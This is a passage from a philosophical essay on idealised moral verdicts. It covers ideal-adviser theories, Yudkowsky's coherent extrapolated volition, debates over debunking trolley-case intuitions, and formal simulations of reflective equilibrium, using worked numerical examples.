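This is an account of what is good for a person. For moral rightness, Railton asks what would be rational from a social point of view, given full information and equal weight for the interests of everyone affected. He acknowledges that this commits him to a moral theory that judges acts by their results. In the footbridge case, this standard would compare the interests of the man with those of the five workers. An adviser's horror at pushing would matter only if it affected somebody's interests, so the standard avoids the conflict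 between subsystems only because it is already close to one side's view.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith comes closer to the idea of a moral verdict. He argues that a person has a reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This adviser has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has worked their desires into a coherent and unified set. The view is constitutive, and it is very demanding because Smith thinks we have such reasons only if all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for someone in that position. If one person could become either of two equally coherent advisers who disagreed, even that person's own advisers would fail this test.

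### Morality as a fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the safety of artificial intelligence, offers a different account in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He treats rightness as a function of many features of a situation, such as whether anyone died, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. Who is judging is not one of those features. On this account, if somebody slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because the word "wrong" refers to the standard he has now, not the one he would have after the pill.

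The function includes both a person's current values and the arguments that would change their mind, so their current values approximate those they would hold after hearing every argument. Nobody can write the function down. Yudkowsky has also called it an "abstracted idealized dynamic" and compares it with multiplication. A calculator that displays 1959 for 19 × 103 obeys the laws of physics but departs from the calculation its user had in mind.

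The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler summary, that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejects this in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) by describing two calculators. When someone types 2 + 3, the first calculates 2 + 3. The second calculates what it is about to display, so anything it displays is correct. He thinks people making moral judgements are like the first calculator, because they ask, for example, what will keep their friends from getting hurt, not what they will decide.

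The comparison explains why changing someone's mind with a pill doesn't change what is right, but it is less helpful for saying which changes of mind are legitimate. Suppose the doctor would permanently favour Alice if she first heard a certain argument about need, and Bill if she first heard one about queues. Her function might return Alice, in which case the argument about queues misleads her, or Bill, in which case the argument about need does. The designer's intentions can settle what a calculator was meant to compute, but nothing obvious settles this for the doctor. Yudkowsky says only that current values approximate an ideal to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent.

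In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a very powerful AI system, called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up closer together. It would act on those wishes where they converged. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B. The proposal concerns what a machine should do and doesn't define rightness. The extrapolation starts from people's present minds, including their wishes about what sort of people to become.

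Yudkowsky called contradictions within what someone would want "muddle". The term describes a divided mind but gives no way to resolve the division. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that we should look for a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts between people who go on disagreeing. Something similar could be true of one person. The doctor would then need a good way to settle disputes between her systems, rather than a hidden aim that they all share.

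### Which comes first, improving or combining?

None of these accounts specifies how to improve a person whose judgements come from several systems. We could improve each system and then combine them, combine them and then improve the result, or let the systems choose the procedure. These methods can give different verdicts from the same facts and original scores.

Suppose the doctor learns all the relevant facts. New tests show that Carl is the most ill, followed by Alice and then Bill. The records show that the clinic wrongly passed over Bill last month. She also discovers that Carl, her brother, has been stealing from her, and that Alice secretly paid her debts. The invented scores from before change as follows:

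| | Alice | Bill | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 9 → 5 | 5 → 2 | 1 → 7 |
| Fairness | 2 | 7 → 10 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 7 → 8 | 4 | 10 → 6 |
| Total | 18 → 15 | 16 | 16 → 18 |

Suppose also that the doctor's mind uses a winner-takes-all rule, so the system with the highest score decides alone. If we give every system the facts and then apply the rule, fairness scores highest, at 10, so Bill gets the medicine.

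Now suppose we combine the systems' attitudes first and then correct the result. Loyalty has the highest score before the doctor learns the facts, so her overall attitude is that of her loyalty system. When we correct that attitude, Alice replaces Carl as the first choice. Fairness no longer counts at this stage, so the clinic's mistake over Bill makes no difference.

Finally, suppose the informed systems vote on which procedure to use, and adding the scores is also an option. Adding selects Carl. Care and fairness both score Carl above Alice, and care and loyalty both score him above Bill. A majority therefore prefers adding to either of the other procedures, and Carl gets the medicine.

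If the systems vote with their original scores instead, we return to the earlier cycle, in which every patient loses to another, so no procedure beats both of its rivals. The doctor would need to decide whether her actual or her improved systems should vote, and why they should vote by majority, before she could learn anything from the vote.

The order of correcting and combining does not always matter. If the doctor's mind had added the scores from the start, Carl would get 18 whether we corrected each system and then added, or added and then applied the same corrections to the totals. The order matters when combining discards information needed for the corrections, as the winner-takes-all rule does.

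A defender of combining first could reply that improving the whole doctor should include activating her sense of fairness. That is reasonable, but it amounts to improving the systems first. We would then need to know whether the improved doctor should keep her winner-takes-all rule. Firth's theory seems to keep it if normal people have it, while Smith's adviser, who seeks coherence, might replace it. Learning more about Alice, Bill and Carl won't tell her whether the rule is part of what makes the verdict hers or a defect like ignorance.

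The same problem arises if the improved doctor still chose by Crockett's softmax rule, because she would have only a probability of favouring each patient. We could remove the noise and take the most likely answer, but that is a further improvement, and it would produce a firm verdict even when one answer was only slightly more likely than the other.

Letting people become who they wish to be respects their own standards, but it may not be neutral, because the wish may come from only one of the competing systems in their mind. Suppose someone wishes they were less squeamish about pushing the man, and the wish comes entirely from the system that counts lives. If we remove the aversion because of that wish, we let one system change the other. The aversion could have prompted the opposite wish, to be the kind of person who would never consider pushing anybody.

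### Can one mind hold all the information?

Even a person with a single system might not have a single informed verdict. In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. The doctor could learn about a patient's suffering from a chart, a film or a long conversation. Brandt asked for vivid representation, but perhaps no single form is the most vivid for every fact. The problem is worse for a divided mind, because different accurate representations might favour different systems. A film of the man falling from the bridge might strengthen a Pavlovian response, while a list of the workers' names and ages might help a model-based system.

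David Sobel argued in 1994 that some information is available only through experience. To compare two ways of life, a person may need to know what living each one is like. But part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be not knowing what the outside world offers, and a fully informed adviser cannot experience that. Letting the adviser live each life in turn and forget it afterwards does not solve this, because they would eventually have to remember all the lives at once. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limits that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

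Rosati adds that people appreciate a life partly through their personality, and that the traits needed to appreciate one life may be incompatible with those needed for another. An adviser who has absorbed every perspective may have so little in common with the original person that the person has no special reason to follow the adviser's preferences. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might regard ordinary life much as we regard severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

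Railton's version partly avoids these problems by asking for advice about A's life as A, with A's limitations. He concedes that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with knowing everything, and compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures. An advantage of his view is that facts about A, not the wishes of A+, determine what is good for A, so advice from a distorted A+ can be wrong. But Zhuang (2025) argues that it is then hard for Railton to explain why these facts should have any authority over A without assuming that authority from the start.

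To judge a single moral case, such as a choice between three patients, the doctor needs the facts that would change her verdict, but she doesn't need to know what every possible life is like. It may be enough that her verdict stays the same across several reasonable ways of presenting those facts. If it doesn't, the theory can allow that some cases have no determinate idealised verdict, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

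### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. When we want to know the time, we trust someone who has a good watch and can see it clearly, because they are more likely to get it right. Constitutive theorists can't explain idealisation this way, since on their view there is no independent moral truth for the idealised person to get right. Enoch suspects that they idealise merely because people's actual attitudes would give embarrassing answers.

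Sobel replied that an uninformed desire may not be about what the person would actually get. Lonnie wants milk because he imagines that it will settle his stomach. Information lets him respond to the milk as it is, so his own attitudes still determine what is good for him. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) finds the approach appealing because it makes a person's good depend on something in the person, so they are not left wondering why they should care about it. Sobel's reply preserves this feature.

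Marko Jurjako replies differently in *Normative Reasons*, using an analogy with colour. Even if being red depends on how things look to people, we can specify the conditions in which looks count and say that someone has misjudged a colour in other conditions. He thinks ordinary talk about reasons assumes only that people can make such mistakes, not that reasons exist independently of everyone's responses. Sobel's answer did not satisfy Enoch, who titled his rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

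Sobel's reply works well for information but less well for calmness, impartiality or coherence. The doctor can understand exactly what giving the medicine to Carl would involve and still favour him because he is her brother, so making her impartial does not correct her understanding of the choice. Dorsey argues that both sides of this debate overlook the very different roles idealisation can play in a theory. The doctor's case suggests that the different improvements need separate justifications.

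### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealised values but argues that no procedure for reaching them is privileged. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. Full information seems to include having read it. They might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say it had opened their eyes. If the resulting attitude is supposed to determine what they should value, they can't settle the matter by asking which attitude is accurate.

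Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure:

- We could choose it without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but facts alone do not say how to weigh simple principles against intuitions, or why a calm judgement beats a passionate one.
- We could use the procedure that the person actually favours. But people may be as divided about procedures as about anything else, and they can be wrong about them. Someone might favour a procedure that stops them from ever learning an unwelcome truth.
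- We could use the procedure that they would favour after idealisation. But then we need a procedure for that idealisation, and so on. Requiring a procedure to endorse itself is too easy, because a person brainwashed into valuing paperclips could approve of the brainwashing for producing more paperclips.

He also asks why a desire about one's desires should outrank the desire it concerns. A woman who wants a colleague to fail but wishes she didn't has two conflicting desires, and calling one of them higher does not give it authority.

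Carlsmith worries about the regress even for generous procedures. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check their work. In an actual inquiry, people can stop when further checking isn't worth the effort. That reason doesn't justify stopping a procedure that is supposed to define the truth, because its results could depend on an arbitrary stopping point.

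One reply is that all reasonable procedures might reach the same verdict, so the choice between them would not matter. Another is to tolerate some disagreement. Every plausible improved version of the doctor would refuse to pour the medicine down the sink, even though they disagree about who should get it. An idealising theory could therefore rule out many acts without ranking all the others. Carlsmith finds this useful but thinks that when procedures diverge, people must partly create their values by choosing which possible selves to trust. The doctor can treat her improved selves as advisers, but she still decides which one to follow.

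This seems the right response for someone who holds a constitutive view and expects lasting disagreement, but it weakens an explanation that attracted people to idealisation, of how the doctor could be wrong about what to value. If her choice creates the standard, she can make mistakes in following it, but it is harder to see how she could choose the wrong standard.

### The realist alternative

Moral realists such as Enoch, who hold that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, don't need the procedures to agree. If only one patient should get the medicine, at least two of the three procedures in the example give the wrong answer, and their disagreement has no effect on which patient it is. Similarly, if two of Firth's observers know every non-moral fact and still disagree about the footbridge case, it could be because knowing those facts is not enough to know what is right.

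Realism easily explains how even an ideally careful person could be mistaken. Its drawback is that agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right either. If every improved version of the doctor favoured Alice, they could all still be wrong, perhaps because they shared a bias that no amount of information would remove. Ben-Moshe's spectator is partly an attempt to avoid this drawback by tying rightness to responses that people could actually come to have.

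A realist can still use idealised verdicts as evidence, but only if they have some reason to think the improvements make a person more reliable. The doctor's systems would then resemble thermometers measuring the same temperature. When two readings differ, averaging them makes sense only if we have no reason to think one of the thermometers is broken.

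## Does knowing how a verdict was produced show whether to trust it?

A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high, and anyone who knows how thermometers work can discount the reading without knowing the true temperature. Some philosophers hope that psychology can expose faulty moral judgements in the same way. If it can, a theory of idealised verdicts would have a principled way to decide which of a person's reactions to correct. It could help determine, for example, whether someone's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge is an error or expresses something they value.

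### Influences that should not matter

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made an argument of this kind soon after the first brain-imaging studies of trolley cases. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, observes that critics often attack a moral theory by showing that it clashes with common intuitions. Applied to the footbridge case, his argument is roughly this:

1. The intuition against pushing is an emotional response that humans evolved when they lived in small groups and could only hurt one another at close range.
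2. It makes no moral difference whether a killer uses a method that was available a million years ago or one that people invented recently.
3. So the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So it gives us no good reason to reject a theory that favours pushing.

Singer concludes that we should not test moral theories by reflective equilibrium either, because that method treats such intuitions as evidence.

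Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that evolution presumably also shaped the thought that it is better to save more people, so an evolutionary origin cannot discredit only one side. Calling the aversion emotional does not discredit it, since many philosophers think emotions help people notice what matters. Even if the aversion is a crude mental shortcut, we need some idea of the right answers to tell whether it goes wrong. Some shortcuts never fail, such as adding up a number's digits to check whether the number is divisible by three.

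Berker thinks the best version of the argument relies on the claim that the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant. But that is a moral claim, and once we accept it, the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which would be just as strong if the intuition were unemotional or if one system produced both kinds of judgement. A deontologist can also make the same kind of argument against the system that counts lives, saying that it ignores something morally relevant by treating people as mere containers of well-being.

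Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, agrees that science alone cannot establish a moral conclusion, but argues that it can help to establish one. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. Nearly everyone already thinks that race should make no difference, but they need the research to learn that these juries are deciding unfairly.

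Greene applies the same reasoning to his experiment about Joe and the workman. Of the people who read that Joe pushed the man with his hands, 31% approved, compared with 63% of those who read that he opened a trapdoor from a distance. Few deontologists would say that muscular force in itself makes a killing worse, so something seems to have distorted these answers.

This is a good reply to the charge that psychology is useless, although the useful evidence comes from a questionnaire, and Greene accepts that the argument does not essentially depend on neuroscience. But the finding supports only a modest correction. Nearly four in ten people rejected the sacrifice even when it was made with a distant switch, so personal force cannot explain their refusal. Greene blames the intuition for the inconsistency because someone who only counted lives would judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but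 so would someone who always refused to kill a person as a means. Greene concedes that deontological thinking could be generally right and our intuitions an imperfect version of it.

### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, gives a more general reason to distrust automatic responses. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for the scenes that the manufacturer had in mind, but a photographer who is trying something new should usually adjust the camera by hand. The argument has these steps:

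1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support characteristically deontological judgements, while conscious reasoning mainly supports characteristically utilitarian ones.
2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through a person's own life, their culture or their evolutionary history.
3. A problem is unfamiliar if people have too little of this experience with it.
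4. So people should rely less on automatic responses, and more on conscious reasoning, when they face unfamiliar problems.
5. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it results from recent cultural change, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts.
6. The footbridge case meets at least one of these conditions.
7. So people should give less weight to the automatic response against pushing.

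Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliable instincts about problems that nothing had prepared them for. The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't assume that utilitarianism is true. Instincts formed without relevant training should be unreliable by any standard.

The weakest step may be pairing automatic responses with deontological judgements. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's dual-process theory on empirical grounds. If people often reach utilitarian answers intuitively too, distrust of automatic responses will count against some of those answers.

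Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that we should abandon Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The notion is certainly hard to apply, because whether the footbridge case is unfamiliar depends on how we describe it. Nobody has experience of stopping a trolley with a stranger's body, but most people have encountered someone who did harm and insisted that it was for the best. Disagreement is also a poor guide to what has gone wrong, because bad reasoning could cause it as easily as bad instincts.

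Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the psychology is unnecessary even if it is correct. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that there is a special objection to harming people as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended this by arguing that an agent who uses a victim treats that person as material for the agent's own plans, which is especially inappropriate among free and equal people. If this defence succeeds, it doesn't matter that an automatic response also favours the doctrine, and if every such defence fails, we should doubt the doctrine even without dual-process theory.

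Greene suspects that philosophers who defend the doctrine are mostly finding reasons for what they already feel. He cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that the order in which philosophers read the cases affected whether they endorsed the doctrine. Lott answers that Greene never examines defences like Quinn's, which do more than summarise intuitions about cases.

Lott is right that a bad motive for giving an argument doesn't make it a bad argument. But he overlooks people who have a strong intuition and no argument for it. Justifications have to stop somewhere, and few people could say much in defence of the belief that five deaths are worse than one. When people have no argument to assess, they still have to decide how far to trust the intuition, and how it was produced then matters more.

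### What learned intuitions are worth

In 2014 Peter Railton defended intuition by pointing to how people acquire it. Greene (2017) recounts his example in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. A defence lawyer has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, so she abandons her usual detached manner, speaks with conviction and wins. She could not have fully explained the feeling that guided her, but it reflected years of experience with how people react. Railton argues that the flexible learning systems behind such feelings also produce moral intuitions, which can therefore respond to real reasons that people struggle to put into words.

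Railton applies this to a story by Jonathan Haidt in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them but can't explain why, which seems to show that the condemnation is irrational. Railton thinks that people may have noticed that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it happened to turn out well.

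Railton also describes someone who pushes an innocent person into a terrorist who is about to board a bus with a bomb. When he asked people informally, most approved of the push, although it is violent, deliberate and fatal to the innocent person. If that result holds, the intuition against pushing people depends on context and is more than a simple alarm. Greene suggests that the push might still feel bad in this case, but that the feeling might be easier to override.

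The model-free account partly supports Railton. A strongly negative value for pushing summarises how past pushes have turned out, and relying on it usually leads to good choices in ordinary life. The account also weakens Singer's appeal to evolution. As Greene points out, an animal with an inborn fear of its predators benefits from its ancestors' experience, which may be a better guide than its own experience.

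But learning produces good intuitions only under two conditions. The learner's experiences must be similar enough to the cases they later judge, and the feedback must reward what they value. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly when ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene thinks the footbridge case fails the first condition, because it stipulates that an act of violence, which normally makes things worse, will have the best result. Political controversies often fail the second, because people win approval for sharing their group's opinions. Careful thought may not correct a bad intuition, because weighing it against a good one can produce a compromise between them.

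Greene imagines one of the well-fed rats that keep pressing a lever for food claiming that it has a duty to press. The rat is confused. But suppose a woman grew fond of a friend who often helped her, and stays loyal after he becomes too ill to help anyone. On the model-free account, her loyalty could also be a value that persists after the rewards that created it have stopped, yet few people would call it a mistake. The lever mattered only as a way to get food, whereas the friend has come to matter for his own sake. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether the aversion to violence is more like the rat's attachment to the lever or the woman's loyalty to her friend, and explaining how people learned the aversion will not settle that disagreement.

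### Slips and moral competence

Linguists also have to separate errors from what they want to describe. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, how they use it in practice. Most English speakers at first reject the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." Given time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. The sentence follows rules they already know, but they rejected it because it overloaded their memory.

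Rawls borrowed this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to describe people's sense of justice from their considered judgements, the ones they make when nothing is likely to distort it. He excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. John Mikhail later took the comparison further, arguing that people share a "universal moral grammar" of unconscious rules, including one much like the doctrine of double effect. On his view, refusing to push the man normally expresses a person's moral competence, whereas Greene sees it as closer to a slip.

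If the refusal were a slip, it should become less common when we remove the likely causes. Mistaken beliefs about the case are one possible cause, but Greene reports that accounting for participants' doubts about whether the plan would work reduced the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about 10%. Haste is another, but giving people more time has little effect on such judgements. The refusal differs in both respects from the rejection of the sentence about the rat.

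Personal force is a better candidate, because many people would deny that it should matter. Suppose Ann refuses either to push the man or to use the trapdoor, because she thinks it wrong to use anyone that way. Her reason applies to both cases, and she endorses it on reflection, so her refusal looks like competence. Ben refuses to push but would use the trapdoor, and he can't defend the difference. By his own standards he has slipped in one of the two cases, though we can't yet tell which. So the same refusal to push can reflect moral competence in one person and be a slip in another.

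Studies of brain damage don't settle the question, because patients with prefrontal damage who approve of the push may have lost either a source of interference or part of their moral competence.

The comparison with language is also limited, because English speakers' shared competence determines what counts as grammatical English, so they can't all be wrong about it. Moral realists think a whole society's moral competence can be wrong, as it was in societies that accepted slavery. Even if Mikhail is right about how people judge, realists will want to know whether the rules they use are good.

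### Deciding what counts as noise

Holyoak and Powell, who developed the theory of deontological coherence, avoid such questions through what they call methodological atheism. They describe how people reach moral judgements but decline to evaluate those judgements against any normative theory. This is a sensible policy for psychologists because, while people's judgements of probability can be checked against the mathematics, the footbridge case has no equally uncontroversial standard. A psychologist who calls it a bias to refuse to push the man has therefore already taken a side in the moral dispute.

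Someone who wants to model idealised verdicts cannot remain neutral in this way, because idealising a person means correcting something. Suppose a modeller starts with the values for pushing from the earlier example of Crockett's rule (+4 model-based, −3 model-free and −1.5 Pavlovian, with *β* at 1). The "idealised" verdict depends on what the modeller removes as noise:

| What the modeller removes | Total for pushing | Probability of favouring the push |
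|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The extra aversion to pushing, compared with the trapdoor | +2 | 0.88 |
| All model-free and Pavlovian values | +4 | 0.98 |
| The model-based value | −4.5 | 0.01 |

The person's choices cannot show which row is right, because all four start from the same model of those choices. Removing only the extra aversion to pushing has the best support if the person sincerely says that personal force shouldn't matter. But the modeller could get the same consistency by making the trapdoor as aversive as the push, which would give both acts a total of −0.5. So the modeller should ask which correction the person accepts, or report both verdicts if the person can't decide.

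Discarding a whole subsystem requires a much stronger moral assumption, which the modeller should state openly. It is also risky because, as Berker points out, many patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any moral standard.

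## Would careful reflection end in a single verdict?

Someone who can't tell which of their reactions to trust might keep thinking until their judgements fit together. This is the idea behind reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. The result is a natural candidate for an idealised verdict. But it gives the doctor a single answer about her medicine only if she would reach the same verdict however her reflection went.

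*Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, people look for principles that match their initial judgements and make only minor changes to those judgements. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics, and they may give up any of their initial judgements. Rawls favoured the wide version, though he doubted that anyone could complete it. He also accepted that the course of a person's reflection might affect their conclusions, but he did not pursue the question.

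### A formal model of reflection

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the narrow version into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and fixed logical relations between them. A person can accept a sentence, accept its negation or have no view, and what they accept makes up their commitments. Their theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Thagard's coherence networks, by contrast, treat principles and judgements as elements of the same kind.

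The person has three aims. Account is the match between what the theory implies and what the person accepts. Systematicity is greater when a theory implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness is the extent to which the person's initial commitments survive. Each has a maximum of 1:

- account = 1 − (*d*/*n*)²
- systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)²
- faithfulness = 1 − (*e*/*n*)²

Here *n* is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. To find *d*, we add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view. The theory has *p* principles and implies *q* sentences, including the principles themselves. The person has dropped or reversed *e* of their initial commitments.

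The achievement function combines the three aims, using weights that add up to 1:

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The person first keeps their commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest *Z*. They then keep that theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest *Z*. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

### Giving up the switch

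Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to four sentences about trolley-style cases:

- *J*: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages
- *W*: a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five
- *B*: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five
- *R*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone

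*R* implies *J* and *B* but contradicts *W*. Suppose someone initially accepts *J*, *W* and *B*, has no view on *R*, and weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

They start by choosing a theory. *R* alone contradicts *W* and adds one sentence they had no view on, so *d* is 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.89. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because no commitment has changed yet. *Z* is therefore 0.942. The closest rival lists *J*, *W* and *B* as separate principles. Its account is 0.99, but its systematicity is only 0.75, so its *Z* is 0.909.

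After adopting *R* as their theory, they revise their commitments. Accepting *R* and reversing *W* raises account to 1 and lowers faithfulness to 0.94, for a *Z* of 0.994. Accepting *R* while keeping *W* would give only 0.966. No further change would raise *Z*, so they stop, now believing that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Thomson changed her mind in a similar way in a 2008 article, the source of Freivogel's example, where she abandoned her earlier view that the bystander may divert it.

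Different weights can produce a different verdict from the same starting point:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Final theory | May the bystander divert the trolley? | Final *Z* | Highest possible *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | *R* | No | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | *J*, *W*, *B* | Yes | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | *J*, *W*, *B* | Yes | 0.950 | 0.988 |

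Someone with the weights in the second row cares more about keeping their initial commitments and less about having a simple theory, so they keep all three verdicts and reject *R*. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own. If people may choose, a person's idealised verdict on a killing could depend on how much they like simple theories.

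### Stopping short of the best state

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The person changes their theory or commitments only when this raises *Z*, so they can never return to a state they have left. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states, so they eventually run out of improvements and stop at a fixed point.

A fixed point need not be a global optimum, which is a state with the highest possible *Z*. In the last row of the table, the person stops at 0.950 with a list of three verdicts as their theory. If they switched their theory to *R* without changing their commitments, *Z* would fall to 0.85. If they kept the list but accepted *R* and reversed *W*, it would fall to 0.79. To reach 0.988, they would have to change their theory and their commitments at the same time, which the process never does.

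How often this happens depends on the set-up. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points in an example with seven sentences, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely, with 200 randomly generated sets of logical relations and 36 combinations of weights. They compared the original model with three variants. Some variants removed the squares from the three measures, and some let the person change their view on only one sentence per step. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives these results:

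| Version | Fixed points that were global optima | Global optima that the process could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Without squares | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence per step | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence per step, without squares | 45% | 14% |

People probably revise their beliefs a few at a time, so the last two rows may be more realistic. In those versions, the share of fixed points that were global optima fell as the number of sentences grew. These are averages over weightings whose results differed widely, and Freivogel and Cacean decline to name a best version. Still, a person whose beliefs have settled has only weak grounds for thinking they couldn't have settled somewhere better.

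There may also be more than one best state. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' cases, a person starts with five commitments, and two incompatible principles each imply three of them. The two resulting equilibria have equally high values of *Z*, and the person reaches one of them at random. Someone whose subsystems supported two opposed principles equally well could be in the same position.

### Do different starting points converge?

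Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that people who begin with different views will end with different views. Freivogel tested this using 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations between seven sentences, with two random sets of initial commitments for each. He counted only full equilibria, meaning global optima in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

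About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to exactly one, while the other 23% could lead the same person to different results. Among pairs in which each member had exactly one possible result, the two results matched 27% of the time.

Partial agreement was more common. The share of pairs with compatible commitments rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. Some of this rise came from people making their own beliefs consistent rather than moving closer together, because many of the random starting points contradicted themselves and so could not be compatible with anything. But the average similarity between the members of a pair also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

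Freivogel also addressed the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For 30 sets of logical relations, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore eliminated most combinations of beliefs, but it eliminated no individual belief, because in all 30 sets every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another.

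Freivogel finds it reassuring that a single starting point led to both answers on every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 simulations. But this test is very lenient, because the doctor's reflection would still fail to give her an answer if her possible equilibria disagreed only about who should get the medicine.

### Meeting cases one at a time

Reflection is order-independent if the same considerations lead a person to the same end point whatever order they come in, as when someone adds up reasons with fixed weights. It is path-dependent if the order can change the end point, as when an early conclusion affects how someone judges a later argument.

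The model of Beisbart and colleagues allows little path dependence, because the person can consider every sentence from the beginning. As Freivogel notes, only random choices between equally good options can lead the same person in different directions. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model people who hear arguments one after another, as real people do.

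In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a paradigm case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. The simulated people classify cases one by one and have intuitions about some of them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the limit or change the paradigm.

An invented example shows how this can lead one person to different verdicts. Suppose someone's paradigm of an acceptable sacrifice is the switch case, in which nobody pushes the victim, the death is a side effect and the victim has not consented. The person also accepts cases that differ from it in at most one of these features. They then hear about a rescuer who, while running to the switch, knocks a willing volunteer off a bridge. This case seems acceptable to them, although it differs from the paradigm in both pushing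 and consent. They could change the paradigm to one that involves pushing, or to one in which the victim consents. Either change would allow both the new case and the switch case.

Later, they consider dropping a volunteer through a trapdoor so that his body stops the trolley. They accept this if they chose the paradigm with consent, because the case differs from it in one feature, and reject it if they chose the paradigm with pushing, because the case differs from that one in all three. Their choice of paradigm therefore determined their verdict on this later case, even though they had no reason to prefer either paradigm when they chose.

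Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten, using a model that guarantees that each member reaches an equilibrium. When members started with different principles, each group ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. The number was small only when everyone started with the same principle, met the cases in the same order, had equally many intuitions, tended to resolve conflicts in the same way and agreed on which features mattered most. Groups with more intuitions diverged more, because every conflict between an intuition and a principle required another choice.

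Ten simulated people who start out alike can also represent ten ways in which one person's reflection might go. Read that way, the results suggest that reflection may not lead to a single idealised verdict, though two features of the model may exaggerate the divergence. First, the simulated people never reconsider a case they have classified, so an early accident has permanent effects. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that everyone reached an equilibrium, and they expect more realistic people to converge no better. Their expectation is doubtful, because someone who could return to the volunteer on the bridge might notice that the choice of paradigm had been arbitrary. Second, the model counts two equilibria as different even if they differ on only one case, so ten people with ten equilibria might agree about nearly everything.

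### From simulations to people

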